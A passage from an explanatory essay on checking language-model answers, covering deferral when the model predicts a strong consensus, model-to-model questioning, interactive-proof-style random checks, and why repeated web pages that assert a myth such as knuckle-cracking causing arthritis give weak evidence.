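Denisov-Blanch and colleagues instead suggest looking the answer up or deferring to a person when the model predicts a strong consensus, but they didn't test this. A model should also predict a strong consensus about the capital of France, so this rule alone would send many easy questions for checking. It would make more sense in subjects where misconceptions are common or errors have serious consequences.

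A second model's approval isn't a dependable reason to skip the lookup. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) had one model question another about its answers to hard science questions and Humanity's Last Exam. The answers that the questioning model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

Under their theory, a useful check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, regardless of the model's arguments for it. For example, if a conference schedule breaks at least one of its 20 requirements, checking a requirement at random has at least a 5% chance of exposing the problem. A faulty schedule then has less than a 5% chance of passing 59 independent random checks. Asking a model to defend its claim about arthritis offers no such guarantee, because it may have learned the supporting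 arguments from the same sources as the myth.

Looking up the answer brings in evidence from outside the model, but a web search can also return pages that repeat the myth. For the knuckle question, useful evidence would be studies that compare people who crack their knuckles with people who don't, or a medical review of such studies. Ten websites that make the same claim without evidence are little better than ten more samples. If no suitable source is available, the system can decline to answer or report that its methods disagree, especially when acting on the wrong answer would be harmful.
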